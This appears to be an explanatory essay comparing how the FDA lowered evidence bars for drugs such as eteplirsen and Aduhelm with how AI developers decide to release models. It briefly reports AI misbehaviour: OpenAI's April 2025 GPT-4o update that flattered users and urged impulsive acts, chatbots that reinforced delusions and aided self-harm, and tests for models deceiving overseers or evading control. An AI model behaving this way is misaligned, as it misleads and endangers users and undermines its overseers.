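# Pressure to Accept Thin Safety Evidence in Drug Approval and AI Release

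## How drugs and AI models are cleared for release, and what thin evidence means

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, must approve a new prescription drug before a company can sell it in the United States. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models have no equivalent regulator. They test a new model for dangerous abilities and behavior and then, in most cases, decide for themselves whether to release it. In both fields, the evidence bar is the amount and kind of evidence that a regulator or developer requires before a product is released.

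People who lose out by waiting for evidence tend to push for a lower standard. Patients with fatal diseases have argued that they will die before better data arrive. AI developers and governments now argue that users want the newest models, that rivals will release theirs anyway, and that the nation must not fall behind. When such arguments succeed, a product may be released on thin evidence. Evidence is thin if it is indirect, hurried, small in amount or unchecked by outsiders, compared with what the decision would ordinarily require. A single drug trial can be enough if it was large and well run and far fewer of the treated patients died. If the company that profits from releasing an AI model ran all the tests and nobody else saw the results, the evidence can be thin even with twenty tests.

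### The legal standard for drugs

Until 1962, a company had to satisfy the FDA only that a new drug was safe. The U.S. Supreme Court described one example in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). When Hynson applied to sell a drug called Lutrexin, the FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims that the drug worked, but let the application through because the law then concerned only safety.

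Congress closed that gap with the Drug Amendments of 1962. Since then the FDA has had to refuse any drug for which there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it will do what its label claims. Substantial evidence means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. Hynson then submitted its evidence for Lutrexin under the new law. A scientific panel reported that the evidence was insufficient, and the FDA gave notice that it intended to withdraw approval.

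A well-controlled trial separates the effect of the drug from everything else that might make a patient seem better. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance for companies, gives spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation as examples. Researchers deal with these by comparing treated patients with a control group, assigning patients to the groups at random, and hiding from patients and doctors which treatment each patient got. The statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, and for a long time the FDA's default was to expect two such trials. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that since 1997 the law has also allowed approval based on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", meaning supporting data from elsewhere, such as trials of closely related drugs.

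The 1962 standard concerns whether a drug works, while AI testing mostly concerns whether a model is dangerous. The two are more comparable than they may seem, because all drugs have side effects, so the FDA treats a drug as safe only if its benefits outweigh its risks. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Thin evidence of benefit therefore weakens the safety judgment too. Unlike drug makers, AI developers don't have to prove that their products are useful, which is left to customers to decide.

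### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome researchers measure to see whether the drug worked. A clinical endpoint measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. Differences in survival can take years to appear, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

The weight given to a surrogate depends on the evidence connecting it to the outcome it stands in for. Trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as grounds for ordinary approval. For sickle cell disease, the agency has treated a rise in hemoglobin of more than one gram per deciliter after 24 weeks as "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will feel or function better. This weaker kind of surrogate can support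 only accelerated approval. Some measurements do not work as surrogates. For example, when a fever-reducing drug lowers a patient's temperature, the drop does not predict the drug's effect on the infection.

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from AIDS activists, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1997. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), also a draft, sets out the conditions:

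- The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition.
- It must offer a meaningful advantage over available treatments. The FDA generally reads this as a requirement of unmet need, that is, a serious condition that available treatments do not adequately address.
- It must have an effect on a surrogate endpoint, or on an early clinical endpoint, that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit.
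- The company must carry out a confirmatory trial to show that the drug really helps patients.

On paper the standard of substantial evidence still applies in full, but a company can meet it with excellent evidence that its drug shrinks tumors. Whether smaller tumors will mean longer lives is, in the FDA's words, "a matter of judgment", which the agency bases on the biology of the disease and whatever data connect the two. If it judges wrongly, patients will have run the risks of a drug that does not help them. The label must therefore disclose the uncertainty, and the company must report on the confirmatory trial about every 180 days. The FDA can withdraw the drug by a fast procedure if the company fails to pursue the trial diligently or promotes the drug misleadingly, if the trial does not verify the benefit, or if other evidence undercuts the drug's safety or effectiveness.

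The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 (FDORA) let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time after it. It also required the agency to specify conditions for the trial, such as enrollment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval. The act revised the procedures for withdrawing approval quickly and, according to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*, provided for a council inside the agency to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent.

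Regular approvals can also rely on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate, with no accelerated approval involved.

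### How a developer clears an AI model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The company that trained it decides whether to release it. Before that decision, staff, sometimes joined by outside testers, usually run safety evaluations, which test what the model can do (help a novice make a pathogen, for instance), how it tends to behave (whether it deceives the people overseeing it) or how well its safeguards hold (whether a determined user can get past its refusals). The company compares the results with its frontier safety framework, its published policy on which tests and safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. If the model has crossed one of the thresholds in that policy, the company is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back. When the company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which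 describes the model, the tests and their results.

All of this was voluntary for years, but *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, made part of it compulsory. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with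 a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

SB 53 lets each developer define its own safety thresholds. The statute sets no minimum for outside testing and doesn't require an official to approve a release. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before. But developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes.

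As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. An executive order set up a framework for oversight but did not make it mandatory, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. By October, however, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system whose terms the administration had not published. In early December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dates are part of a "nonbinding" accord with the White House, according to a Semafor report quoted in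 Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### One bar for drugs, many for AI

The main difference is that the FDA applies one legal standard to all firms, while AI developers largely set their own. The FDA will accept less evidence for some drugs than for others, depending on how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have alternatives. But a drug company cannot lower the standard itself, and it has to prove just as much when a competitor is rushing. Anyone who wants a lower standard has to persuade Congress or the FDA, and the resulting changes are usually recorded in statutes and guidance documents.

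An AI company can change how much safety evidence it requires before releasing a model without anyone else's consent, though in California it will have to publish and explain a material change. Competition also affects this decision more directly than it does in drug approval, because a company that waits for more evidence can't be sure its rivals will do the same.

### Five ways an evidence bar can fall

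Evidence requirements can be loosened in five ways: requiring fewer tests, allowing less time, lowering the standard of proof, shifting the burden of proof, and accepting a promise of later evidence. A single decision can involve several of these.

In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that the agency's default requirement would change from two trials to one trial plus confirmatory evidence. BioPharma Dive pointed out that many recent drugs had already reached the market on one main trial, so the change partly reflected existing practice. To illustrate the purpose of a second trial with invented but plausible numbers, suppose that companies bring 1,000 drugs to final trials, that 100 of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has a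 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. After one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones have passed, so about one success in five is false. After two trials, 81 working drugs remain and, on average, less than one useless one. The second trial removes nearly all the false successes but also rejects nine drugs that work. Under the new default, the confirmatory evidence has to identify the false successes instead.

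The FDA acknowledges that trials for accelerated approval may be smaller or shorter than usual, so it may know less about rare or delayed side effects when it approves the drug. A harm that takes two years to appear, for example, cannot show up in a six-month trial, however carefully the company runs it.

A standard of proof can weaken even when the number and length of the tests stay the same. The FDA's 2026 draft allows a threshold looser than the conventional 2.5 percent in some circumstances, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis. In the example above, a 5 percent threshold would let through 45 useless drugs alongside the 90 that work, so a third of the successes would be false. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked to begin with, only about 5 percent of the successes would be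 false. The FDA therefore has a sound statistical reason to be flexible when earlier evidence for a drug is strong, but not when the only reason is the urgency of the disease. According to the draft, even 2.5 percent may be too lenient when the earlier evidence is weak.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the 1962 law, that side is the company, because the FDA must refuse a drug if it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe. Arnold & Porter suggests that the one-trial default could shift part of this burden, because the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. For AI models, the burden mostly starts with the government. A developer can release a model whose dangers are uncertain, and under SB 53 the state's remedy is to show afterward that the developer broke the rules.

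Accelerated approval relies on evidence promised for later, and sales can begin years before the confirmatory trial has results. The promise means little if the regulator cannot insist on it. The FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay told a conference covered by RAPS that before FDORA, when a drug met all the criteria but the confirmatory study was missing, "we couldn't say no". The AI companies' agreement to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 is also a promise of later evidence, since people are already using their current models. The FDA has statutory power to take a drug off the market if the company breaks its promise, whereas the AI agreement is nonbinding and carries no such penalty.

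## The case from patients who cannot wait

Patients with fatal diseases make the oldest and most successful argument for approving drugs on thin evidence. They argue that someone who will soon die loses more if a working drug arrives late than if they take a drug that turns out to be useless. Since the patient bears both losses, they say, the patient should decide, with a doctor's advice, which risk to take.

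An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a patient has a year to live, and a new drug has a 20 percent chance of adding two years, a 5 percent chance of killing immediately, and otherwise no effect. On average, the patient gains 4.8 months from the first possibility and loses 0.6 months from the second, so taking the drug makes sense even though it will probably do nothing. A full set of trials would show how well the drug works and how often it kills, but the patient would die before they finished. *Expediting Oncology Drug Approvals* (Sung, 2005) reports that the three phases of human testing take about five years on average.

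This calculation depends on the patient having little time left. For someone with twenty good years ahead, the same 5 percent risk of death means losing 12 months on average, far more than the drug is likely to add.

The claim that patients should decide for themselves supports access to a drug more directly than it supports approval. The FDA can let a dying person take an experimental drug without telling everyone else that it works, and it began doing so informally in the 1970s. But doctors had to petition for each patient, and companies were wary because they had to supply the drug free, as Sung explains. Approval removes both obstacles, but it also affects people who never agreed to the risk, such as later patients who assume that an approved drug works, and the insurers and taxpayers who pay for it.

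### From Laetrile to accelerated approval

In the 1970s, many cancer patients wanted Laetrile, a drug made from apricot pits, though no controlled trial had shown that it worked. *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient* (Grossman, 2015) reports that half the states legalized it and at least 110 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to repeal the FDA's power to judge whether drugs are effective. In 1979, the Supreme Court refused to exempt drugs for the terminally ill from the approval requirements. Three years later, a clinical trial found that Laetrile did nothing for cancer patients. Having little to lose had given these patients a reason to take chances, but it could not help them judge which treatments were worth trying.

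AIDS patients had a stronger case. In the mid-1980s people often died within a year or two of diagnosis, no approved treatment existed, and plausible drugs were in development. Larry Kramer, a founder of the protest group ACT UP, said people with AIDS were more than willing to be guinea pigs. In 1986 the FDA let some patients outside the clinical trials take AZT, an experimental antiviral drug. The agency approved AZT in 1987, less than two years after its maker applied to begin human testing and without the large final-stage trials usually expected.

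The evidence for AZT was better than that history suggests. Researchers had stopped the main placebo-controlled trial early because 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The trial was small and short, but it measured survival directly.

The activists' next demands concerned drugs with weaker support. Late in 1987, an FDA advisory committee recommended against approving ganciclovir, a treatment for an eye infection that blinded many people with AIDS. In 1988, ACT UP staged a symbolic takeover of the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some protesters posed as corpses on the grass under cardboard tombstones. In the protest handbook, activists answered the FDA's claim that it existed to protect consumers by writing that "people with HIV are consumers too".

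Eight days later, the FDA issued a rule that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after mid-stage (Phase 2) trials alone. Work on the rule must have started before the protest, because eight days is too short to write a regulation, but Grossman describes the FDA as more responsive afterward. The FDA then allowed patients who could not join the trials of ddI, a drug related to AZT, to take it while testing continued. In 1991 it approved ddI before the Phase 2 trials were complete, relying on surrogate endpoints instead of survival.

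The accelerated approval rules of 1992 turned what the FDA had done for ddI into a general policy. Over five years, the agency had gone from requiring fewer trials to accepting unfinished ones, and then to accepting indirect measurements with a promise to confirm the results later. The policy soon spread beyond AIDS. By Sung's count, the FDA used accelerated approval for nearly a third of the sixty cancer drugs it approved between 1995 and the mid-2000s.

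The protease inhibitors, the next generation of HIV drugs, were the activists' best vindication. In March 1996 the FDA granted accelerated approval to one of them, indinavir, 42 days after receiving the application. The drug reduced the virus in patients' blood and raised their counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The following year, a trial of 1,156 patients showed that adding indinavir to two older drugs cut the share who developed an AIDS-defining illness or died from 11 percent to 6 percent. Some patients who got indinavir in 1996 would have died waiting for that result. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 1997, as combinations of this kind came into use.

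Surrogates were not always reliable, even for HIV. The Concorde trial compared people without symptoms who took AZT immediately with others who waited until they fell ill. Those who started early had higher CD4 counts but lived no longer, and some activists began asking for better trials as well as faster ones. The success of the protease inhibitors is therefore good evidence for relying on a surrogate that closely tracks the disease, but much weaker evidence for accepting any available surrogate because the disease is terrible.

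### Organized patients and faster reviews

Other patients copied the AIDS groups. The number of large nonprofits devoted to particular diseases grew from 400 at the start of the 1990s to more than 1,000 in 2003, according to Grossman.

In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter tested whether this kind of organization affects how fast the FDA reviews drugs. He models a drug review as a decision about when to stop gathering information. A longer review lowers the chance of approving a bad drug, which would damage the agency's reputation. But waiting also hurts the agency politically, especially when patients and journalists are complaining. If the model is right, the FDA should approve drugs sooner when the complaints are louder.

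Carpenter examined 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were faster for diseases that received more media coverage and for diseases whose richest patient organization had more money. Shifts in party control of the government had no detectable effect on review speed.

These are correlations, and they concern speed. The FDA can finish a review sooner by moving the application up the queue, without accepting less evidence. Companies may also prepare better applications for diseases that attract money and attention. In a later article, Carpenter and Mark Fendrick named both increased staffing and the growing organization and visibility of patients as main causes of faster approvals. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the FDA hurries only when the medical need is greatest, because a patient group's wealth is a poor measure of how sick its members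 are. Finding out whether pressure can also change the evidence that the FDA accepts requires looking at individual decisions.

### Eteplirsen, 2016

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease have almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of repeated movement. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die before they are forty. In 2016 there was no approved drug specifically for the disease. Sarepta Therapeutics, a small company, had designed eteplirsen to help the roughly 13 percent of patients with a suitable mutation make a shortened but partly working form of dystrophin.

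Sarepta's main trial had 12 participants, all boys. Four received a placebo and eight received the drug at one of two doses. After 24 weeks the placebo group switched to the drug, which ended the controlled comparison. The main clinical endpoint was how far the boys could walk in six minutes, and the drug showed no effect on it at 24 or 48 weeks.

The investigators nevertheless reported a huge increase in dystrophin in a 2013 paper. Their method counted a muscle fiber as positive if it contained any dystrophin at all. With the FDA's help, Sarepta later used a better test to measure the amount of dystrophin after 180 weeks of treatment, and the average was 0.93 percent of normal. By then the paper and a company press release had raised "wildly unrealistic expectations" among families, in the words of Ellis Unger, who headed the FDA office reviewing the drug. The exaggerated early results had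 made better evidence harder to get, and Sarepta maintained that a new placebo-controlled trial was no longer feasible.

An FDA advisory committee reviewed the application on April 25, 2016. More than a thousand patients and supporters filled a hotel ballroom, and 109 members of Congress had signed a letter urging flexibility. Of the 52 speakers in the public session, 51 favored approval. One patient told the committee that 0.9 percent of normal dystrophin let him feed himself and was "life changing". Several committee members struggled to reconcile such accounts with the trial data, in which the boys' condition steadily worsened.

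Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, made the patients' argument to the committee in regulatory terms. She said reviewers work hard to avoid approving a drug that fails but give little thought to the opposite mistake, rejecting a drug that works. In a devastating disease, patients bear most of the harm from that second mistake, yet they have little say in how the agency applies its standards.

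The committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favor came from its consumer representative and two patient representatives, so the other members opposed it 7 to 3. Only three members voted for ordinary approval.

In June, Woodcock asked for biopsies from a second, ongoing trial. She told Sarepta in a letter to expect approval within four business days if the biopsies showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The average increase was between 0.22 and 0.32 percent of normal, depending on how analysts treated readings too low to measure. Only one of the 12 boys gained more than 1 percent.

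Everyone at the FDA agreed that the increase was real, that dystrophin was a suitable surrogate and that the disease was grave enough for accelerated approval. They disagreed about whether so small an increase was "reasonably likely" to help patients, and no regulation defines that phrase. In *Agency Scientific Dispute*, his appeal against the approval, Unger (2016) argued that patients would need about 10 percent of normal dystrophin to change the course of the disease, though results were hard to compare between laboratories. Because dystrophin is a structural protein, a trace of it can't do the work of a normal amount, although a trace of an enzyme sometimes can. Unger compared the effect to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow.

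In her memo of July 14, Woodcock rejected the 10 percent threshold, arguing that it came from older laboratory methods that overstated low levels of dystrophin. She cited boys whose mutations let them make traces of the protein and who kept walking about two years longer than others. In her view, a drug did not have to turn Duchenne into a mild disease, because even six more months of walking would matter to a child. She also found that trial participants with more dystrophin had declined more slowly. When Unger repeated that analysis using all of each boy's test scores, only a slight trend remained, and it depended on one or two patients.

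Woodcock had good reasons to doubt that 10 percent was a minimum, but they did not show that 0.3 percent was enough, and her case for that figure was weak. Unger accepted that some patients might benefit but argued that a possible benefit did not meet the legal test.

Of the five ways to loosen an evidence requirement, lowering the standard of proof mattered most here. Woodcock described the decision as "the greatest flexibility possible" under the statute. She also shifted the burden of proof by counting the lack of a known threshold in the drug's favor. And she relied on later evidence from confirmatory trials, which in her view existed for this kind of uncertainty.

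Sarepta's finances also came up before the internal board that heard Unger's appeal. According to Borio (2016), *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, a memo by the FDA's acting chief scientist, Woodcock told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. She noted that the company's share price had fallen after the committee's vote and risen after her June letter. Her own decision memo instead justified flexibility on the grounds that the disease was fatal and struck children, the eligible group was tiny, and no other treatment existed.

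A company's need for money has no bearing on whether its drug works, but it matters to patients because a bankrupt company can't finish its trials or develop the next drug. This is a reason to fund research. Accelerated approval is an odd way to do that, because patients and insurers pay for the drug as if it worked. Sarepta priced eteplirsen at about $300,000 per patient per year.

It is hard to say how much the patients' campaign changed the outcome. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval, and some of the correspondence was abusive. He warned that the decision would suggest that "political pressure and even intimidation" guided the agency. He and another reviewer told the board that Woodcock seemed focused on pressure from patient groups and Congress. But she had long believed that her staff were too conservative about accelerated approval, and she had leaned toward approving eteplirsen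 since 2014. She said she became involved partly because of the public interest the 2013 paper had aroused. The campaign seems to have brought the drug to the attention of a senior official who already agreed with its argument.

The board found that Unger had a fair chance to make his case, but it called Woodcock's early and extensive involvement "troubling". Before the reviewers had finished even their draft reviews, she had told them she intended to approve the drug. Borio added her personal judgment that the data were inadequate and that, since eteplirsen appeared safe, Sarepta should have tested much higher doses. Meanwhile, Duchenne specialists wrote to Woodcock on UCLA letterhead to object to the delay (UCLA 2016). On September 16, FDA commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgment and authority, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, and the FDA announced the approval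 three days later. Sarepta later won accelerated approval for other Duchenne drugs, including the gene therapy Elevidys.

Unger also disputed the idea that these patients had nothing to lose. Weekly infusions often require a permanent catheter, which can cause serious infections, and families who believed in eteplirsen might stop the steroids that probably do help. He pointed to a 1990s operation in which surgeons used a laser to bore channels through the heart muscle of patients with severe chest pain and no other options. Small studies without proper controls reported large improvements, and thousands of people had the operation. Better trials later found that it did not work. In the pooled studies, 6.8 percent of treated patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.8 percent of untreated ones.

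### Aduhelm, 2021

Aduhelm, an antibody made by Biogen, removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had tested it far more thoroughly than Sarepta had tested eteplirsen, in two trials of identical design with more than 3,200 patients in total. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Seven months later, with more data, it announced that one had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no benefit. About four in ten patients on the high dose developed brain swelling or small bleeds, most without serious symptoms.

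In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency's statisticians also opposed approval. FDA officials had told the committee that they were not using plaque as a surrogate for effectiveness, so the members never voted on whether it would be a good surrogate.

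On June 7, 2021, the FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval because the drug removed plaque, which the agency now considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Biogen had until 2030 to report the results of a confirmatory trial. Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned from the advisory committee in protest. Kesselheim called the approval probably the worst drug approval decision in recent American history.

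The switch was a reversal for the FDA's neurology staff. At the eteplirsen hearing five years earlier, Billy Dunn, then head of the neurology division, had told the committee that accelerated approval was "not a rescue strategy" for data too weak to support ordinary approval. By 2021 Dunn headed the FDA's neuroscience office and supported approving Aduhelm.

Patient groups had campaigned hard for the drug. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest of them, urged the FDA to weigh the uncertainty in the data against what the disease would do to patients without treatment. The FDA had not approved a new type of Alzheimer's drug since 2003, and people in the early stages knew that by the end of another long trial they might no longer recognize their families.

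The argument fits Aduhelm less well than it fits the early HIV drugs. The patients in Aduhelm's trials had mild symptoms and often years of reasonable life ahead, so they had more to lose from a harmful drug. The FDA also already had results from two large clinical trials, which disagreed, so it was not choosing between acting on a surrogate and waiting for the first clinical results. The surrogate also had a poor record at the time, since several earlier drugs that reduced amyloid had failed to slow the disease. The evidence for it improved in 2022, when a large trial showed that lecanemab, a similar antibody, modestly slowed decline. But that result came after the FDA's decision and concerned a different drug.

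For Aduhelm, the FDA lowered the standard of proof without reducing the number or length of the tests. It switched from an endpoint on which the evidence conflicted to one on which the drug clearly succeeded, and it accepted a promise that clinical evidence would follow within nine years.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, the December 2022 staff report of an investigation by two House committees, found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year beginning July 2019. It concluded that the agency had failed to document its contacts properly. FDA staff also worked with the company on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. The original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease,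 although Biogen had tested the drug only in people at an early stage of the disease. The company priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and its internal forecasts put peak revenue as high as $18 billion a year.

The Alzheimer's Association argued in public that patients should not have to wait, while Biogen had an extraordinary amount of private contact with the officials who would decide. The association's campaign gave those officials a sympathetic reason to approve the drug, but the investigators' evidence does not establish that it caused the switch.

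### Who pays for patient groups

Critics object that many groups speaking for patients take money from the companies whose drugs they support. Rose and colleagues (2017), in *Patient Advocacy Organizations, Industry Funding, and Conflicts of Interest*, received 289 responses to a survey of American patient organizations. About 67 percent of the groups had received industry funding in the previous year, and 12 percent got more than half their income from industry. About 8 percent reported feeling pressure to align their positions with donors' interests. Larger groups are more likely to have industry ties. McCoy and colleagues (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations*, examined 104 organizations with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39 percent had a current or former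 industry executive on their governing board.

The groups reply that the money pays for research, education and services that nobody else will fund, and that donors do not set their positions. For many of them, the money is a small part of the budget. The Alzheimer's Association has said that about 1 percent of its revenue comes from the drug industry, and it called Aduhelm's price "simply unacceptable" days after welcoming the approval. Patients have also pushed for speed without companies prompting them. ACT UP demanded faster approvals from the FDA while fighting the maker of AZT over its price, and even disrupted trading at the New York Stock Exchange in that fight.

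Patients and companies share an interest in getting working drugs approved quickly. Their interests differ when a drug doesn't work, because the company still earns money from every sale and the patient gets no benefit. At the eteplirsen hearing, the director of the Jett Foundation, a Duchenne charity, promised that her group would support withdrawing the drug if later trials showed it did not work, because "we only want drugs that work". Her son was taking eteplirsen, and there is no reason to doubt that she meant it. But earlier that day, Sarepta had given her foundation part of its own presentation time.

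Industry money can distort the debate without changing what any patient believes. A company can fund groups that already agree with it, helping them hire staff, travel to hearings and attract press coverage. If Carpenter's results are right, such wealth and publicity are associated with faster reviews. Congress recognized part of the problem in 2012, when it told the FDA to look for patient representatives with little or no financial interest in the industry.

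Another imbalance is that patients who want a particular drug know who they are and can organize, but those who would be harmed by a useless drug, or would miss out on a better one because research had been misdirected, usually can't identify themselves in advance. Disclosure of funding would not fix this. The one public speaker who opposed eteplirsen came from a research organization, the National Center for Health Research. The audience had applauded everyone else but was silent when she left the podium.

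## The case from AI users who want access

Few people will die waiting for a better AI model, so the users' case for early release starts with how much they already rely on the models they have. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, found in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) that between April and November 2025, the share of American adults using AI every day rose from 14 to 21 percent in their personal lives and from 15 to 23 percent at work. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), one in ten adults reported using chatbots for emotional support.

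Users who want access lose something when a release is delayed, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would save an office worker 20 minutes a day. Over three more months of testing, that worker would lose about 20 hours. Ten million such workers would lose 200 million hours, or roughly 100,000 years of full-time work, and no incident report would record the loss. If the new model also makes fewer mistakes about medicine or law, waiting does some harm too, because people will keep asking the old one.

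Users can also argue that the choice is theirs. Adults may drink, climb mountains and take advice from astrologers. Someone who wants a warmer or less guarded chatbot can reasonably ask why a company's safety staff should overrule that choice, at least where nobody else bears the risk. OpenAI (2026) endorsed this idea in January when it described plans for an adult version of ChatGPT based on "the principle of treating adults like adults".

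These losses are real, but they differ from a dying patient's. The office worker starts saving 20 minutes a day as soon as testing ends, whereas a patient with a year to live gains nothing from a drug that arrives in two. Users who are ill and cannot get treatment come closest to the patient's position.

### Therapy chatbots and unmet need

*The AI Chatbot Is In*, an article by the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, reports that about 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness and that many of them lack access to good treatment. Supporters of therapy chatbots therefore appeal to unmet need, as AIDS activists did for experimental drugs, because therapists are scarce and a chatbot is available at any hour.

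On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency had by then authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case the agency gave the committee, in which a doctor prescribes a therapy chatbot for home use to an adult with major depression who has repeatedly refused to see a therapist. The case favored the product because this patient would otherwise have had no therapy.

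Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described Therabot, a chatbot his team had tested in a randomized trial. The team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or ineffective. The researchers then wrote their own training material, based on cognitive behavioral therapy, and used it to build Therabot. In the trial, Therabot's users showed strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But staff monitored every message for safety in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so a company that sold the same software without clinicians watching would be selling a product the trial didn't test.

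Jacobson pointed out that people already use general-purpose chatbots as therapists, without any regulation, and he warned the FDA against rigid rules such as making every product prescription-only. If chatbots designed for therapy can't reach the market, people will keep using the general-purpose ones. This is a good reason to give developers a workable route to approval, but a weaker reason to accept thin evidence, since Jacobson's own team managed to run a randomized trial.

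Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a psychology app called Ash, cited the same need in arguing that the FDA should keep its existing, lighter rules for low-risk "wellness" products, which do not claim to treat a disease. When a committee member asked how users would know the difference, Hull said the app repeatedly tells them that it cannot diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. That advice is sensible, but the people his argument was about have no professional care and would struggle to follow it.

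Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, regardless of the product's label. Her group had supplied the only public opponent of eteplirsen. Two academic researchers presented evidence that general-purpose chatbots had reinforced delusions and helped users harm themselves. If they are right, the widespread use of untested chatbots could justify stricter rules for them as easily as looser rules for their specialized competitors.

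The committee agreed that a prescription chatbot could shorten waits and reach people in rural areas. Members still wanted trials to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their scores on a symptom questionnaire, and to count how often the chatbot misses signs of danger. For versions sold without a prescription, they wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators.

They also wanted a better comparison than a waiting list, in which some participants get the chatbot at once and the others get it later. Such a trial can show that the chatbot is better than no treatment, which is useful to know for a patient with no other options. But people often feel better simply because they are getting attention, so the trial can't show whether the therapy helped or whether any friendly conversation would have done as well. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute,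 which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that studies of digital tools show the greatest benefit in people who receive no other care. She accepted that the heavy use of waiting lists in those studies was a valid concern.

The committee only advises the FDA, but this time the argument from unmet need did not persuade it to ask for less evidence. The larger gap is that the FDA requires evidence for a chatbot whose maker claims it treats depression, but not for a general-purpose chatbot that a depressed person can open tonight.

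### The flattering update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and is unusually candid about a release decision.

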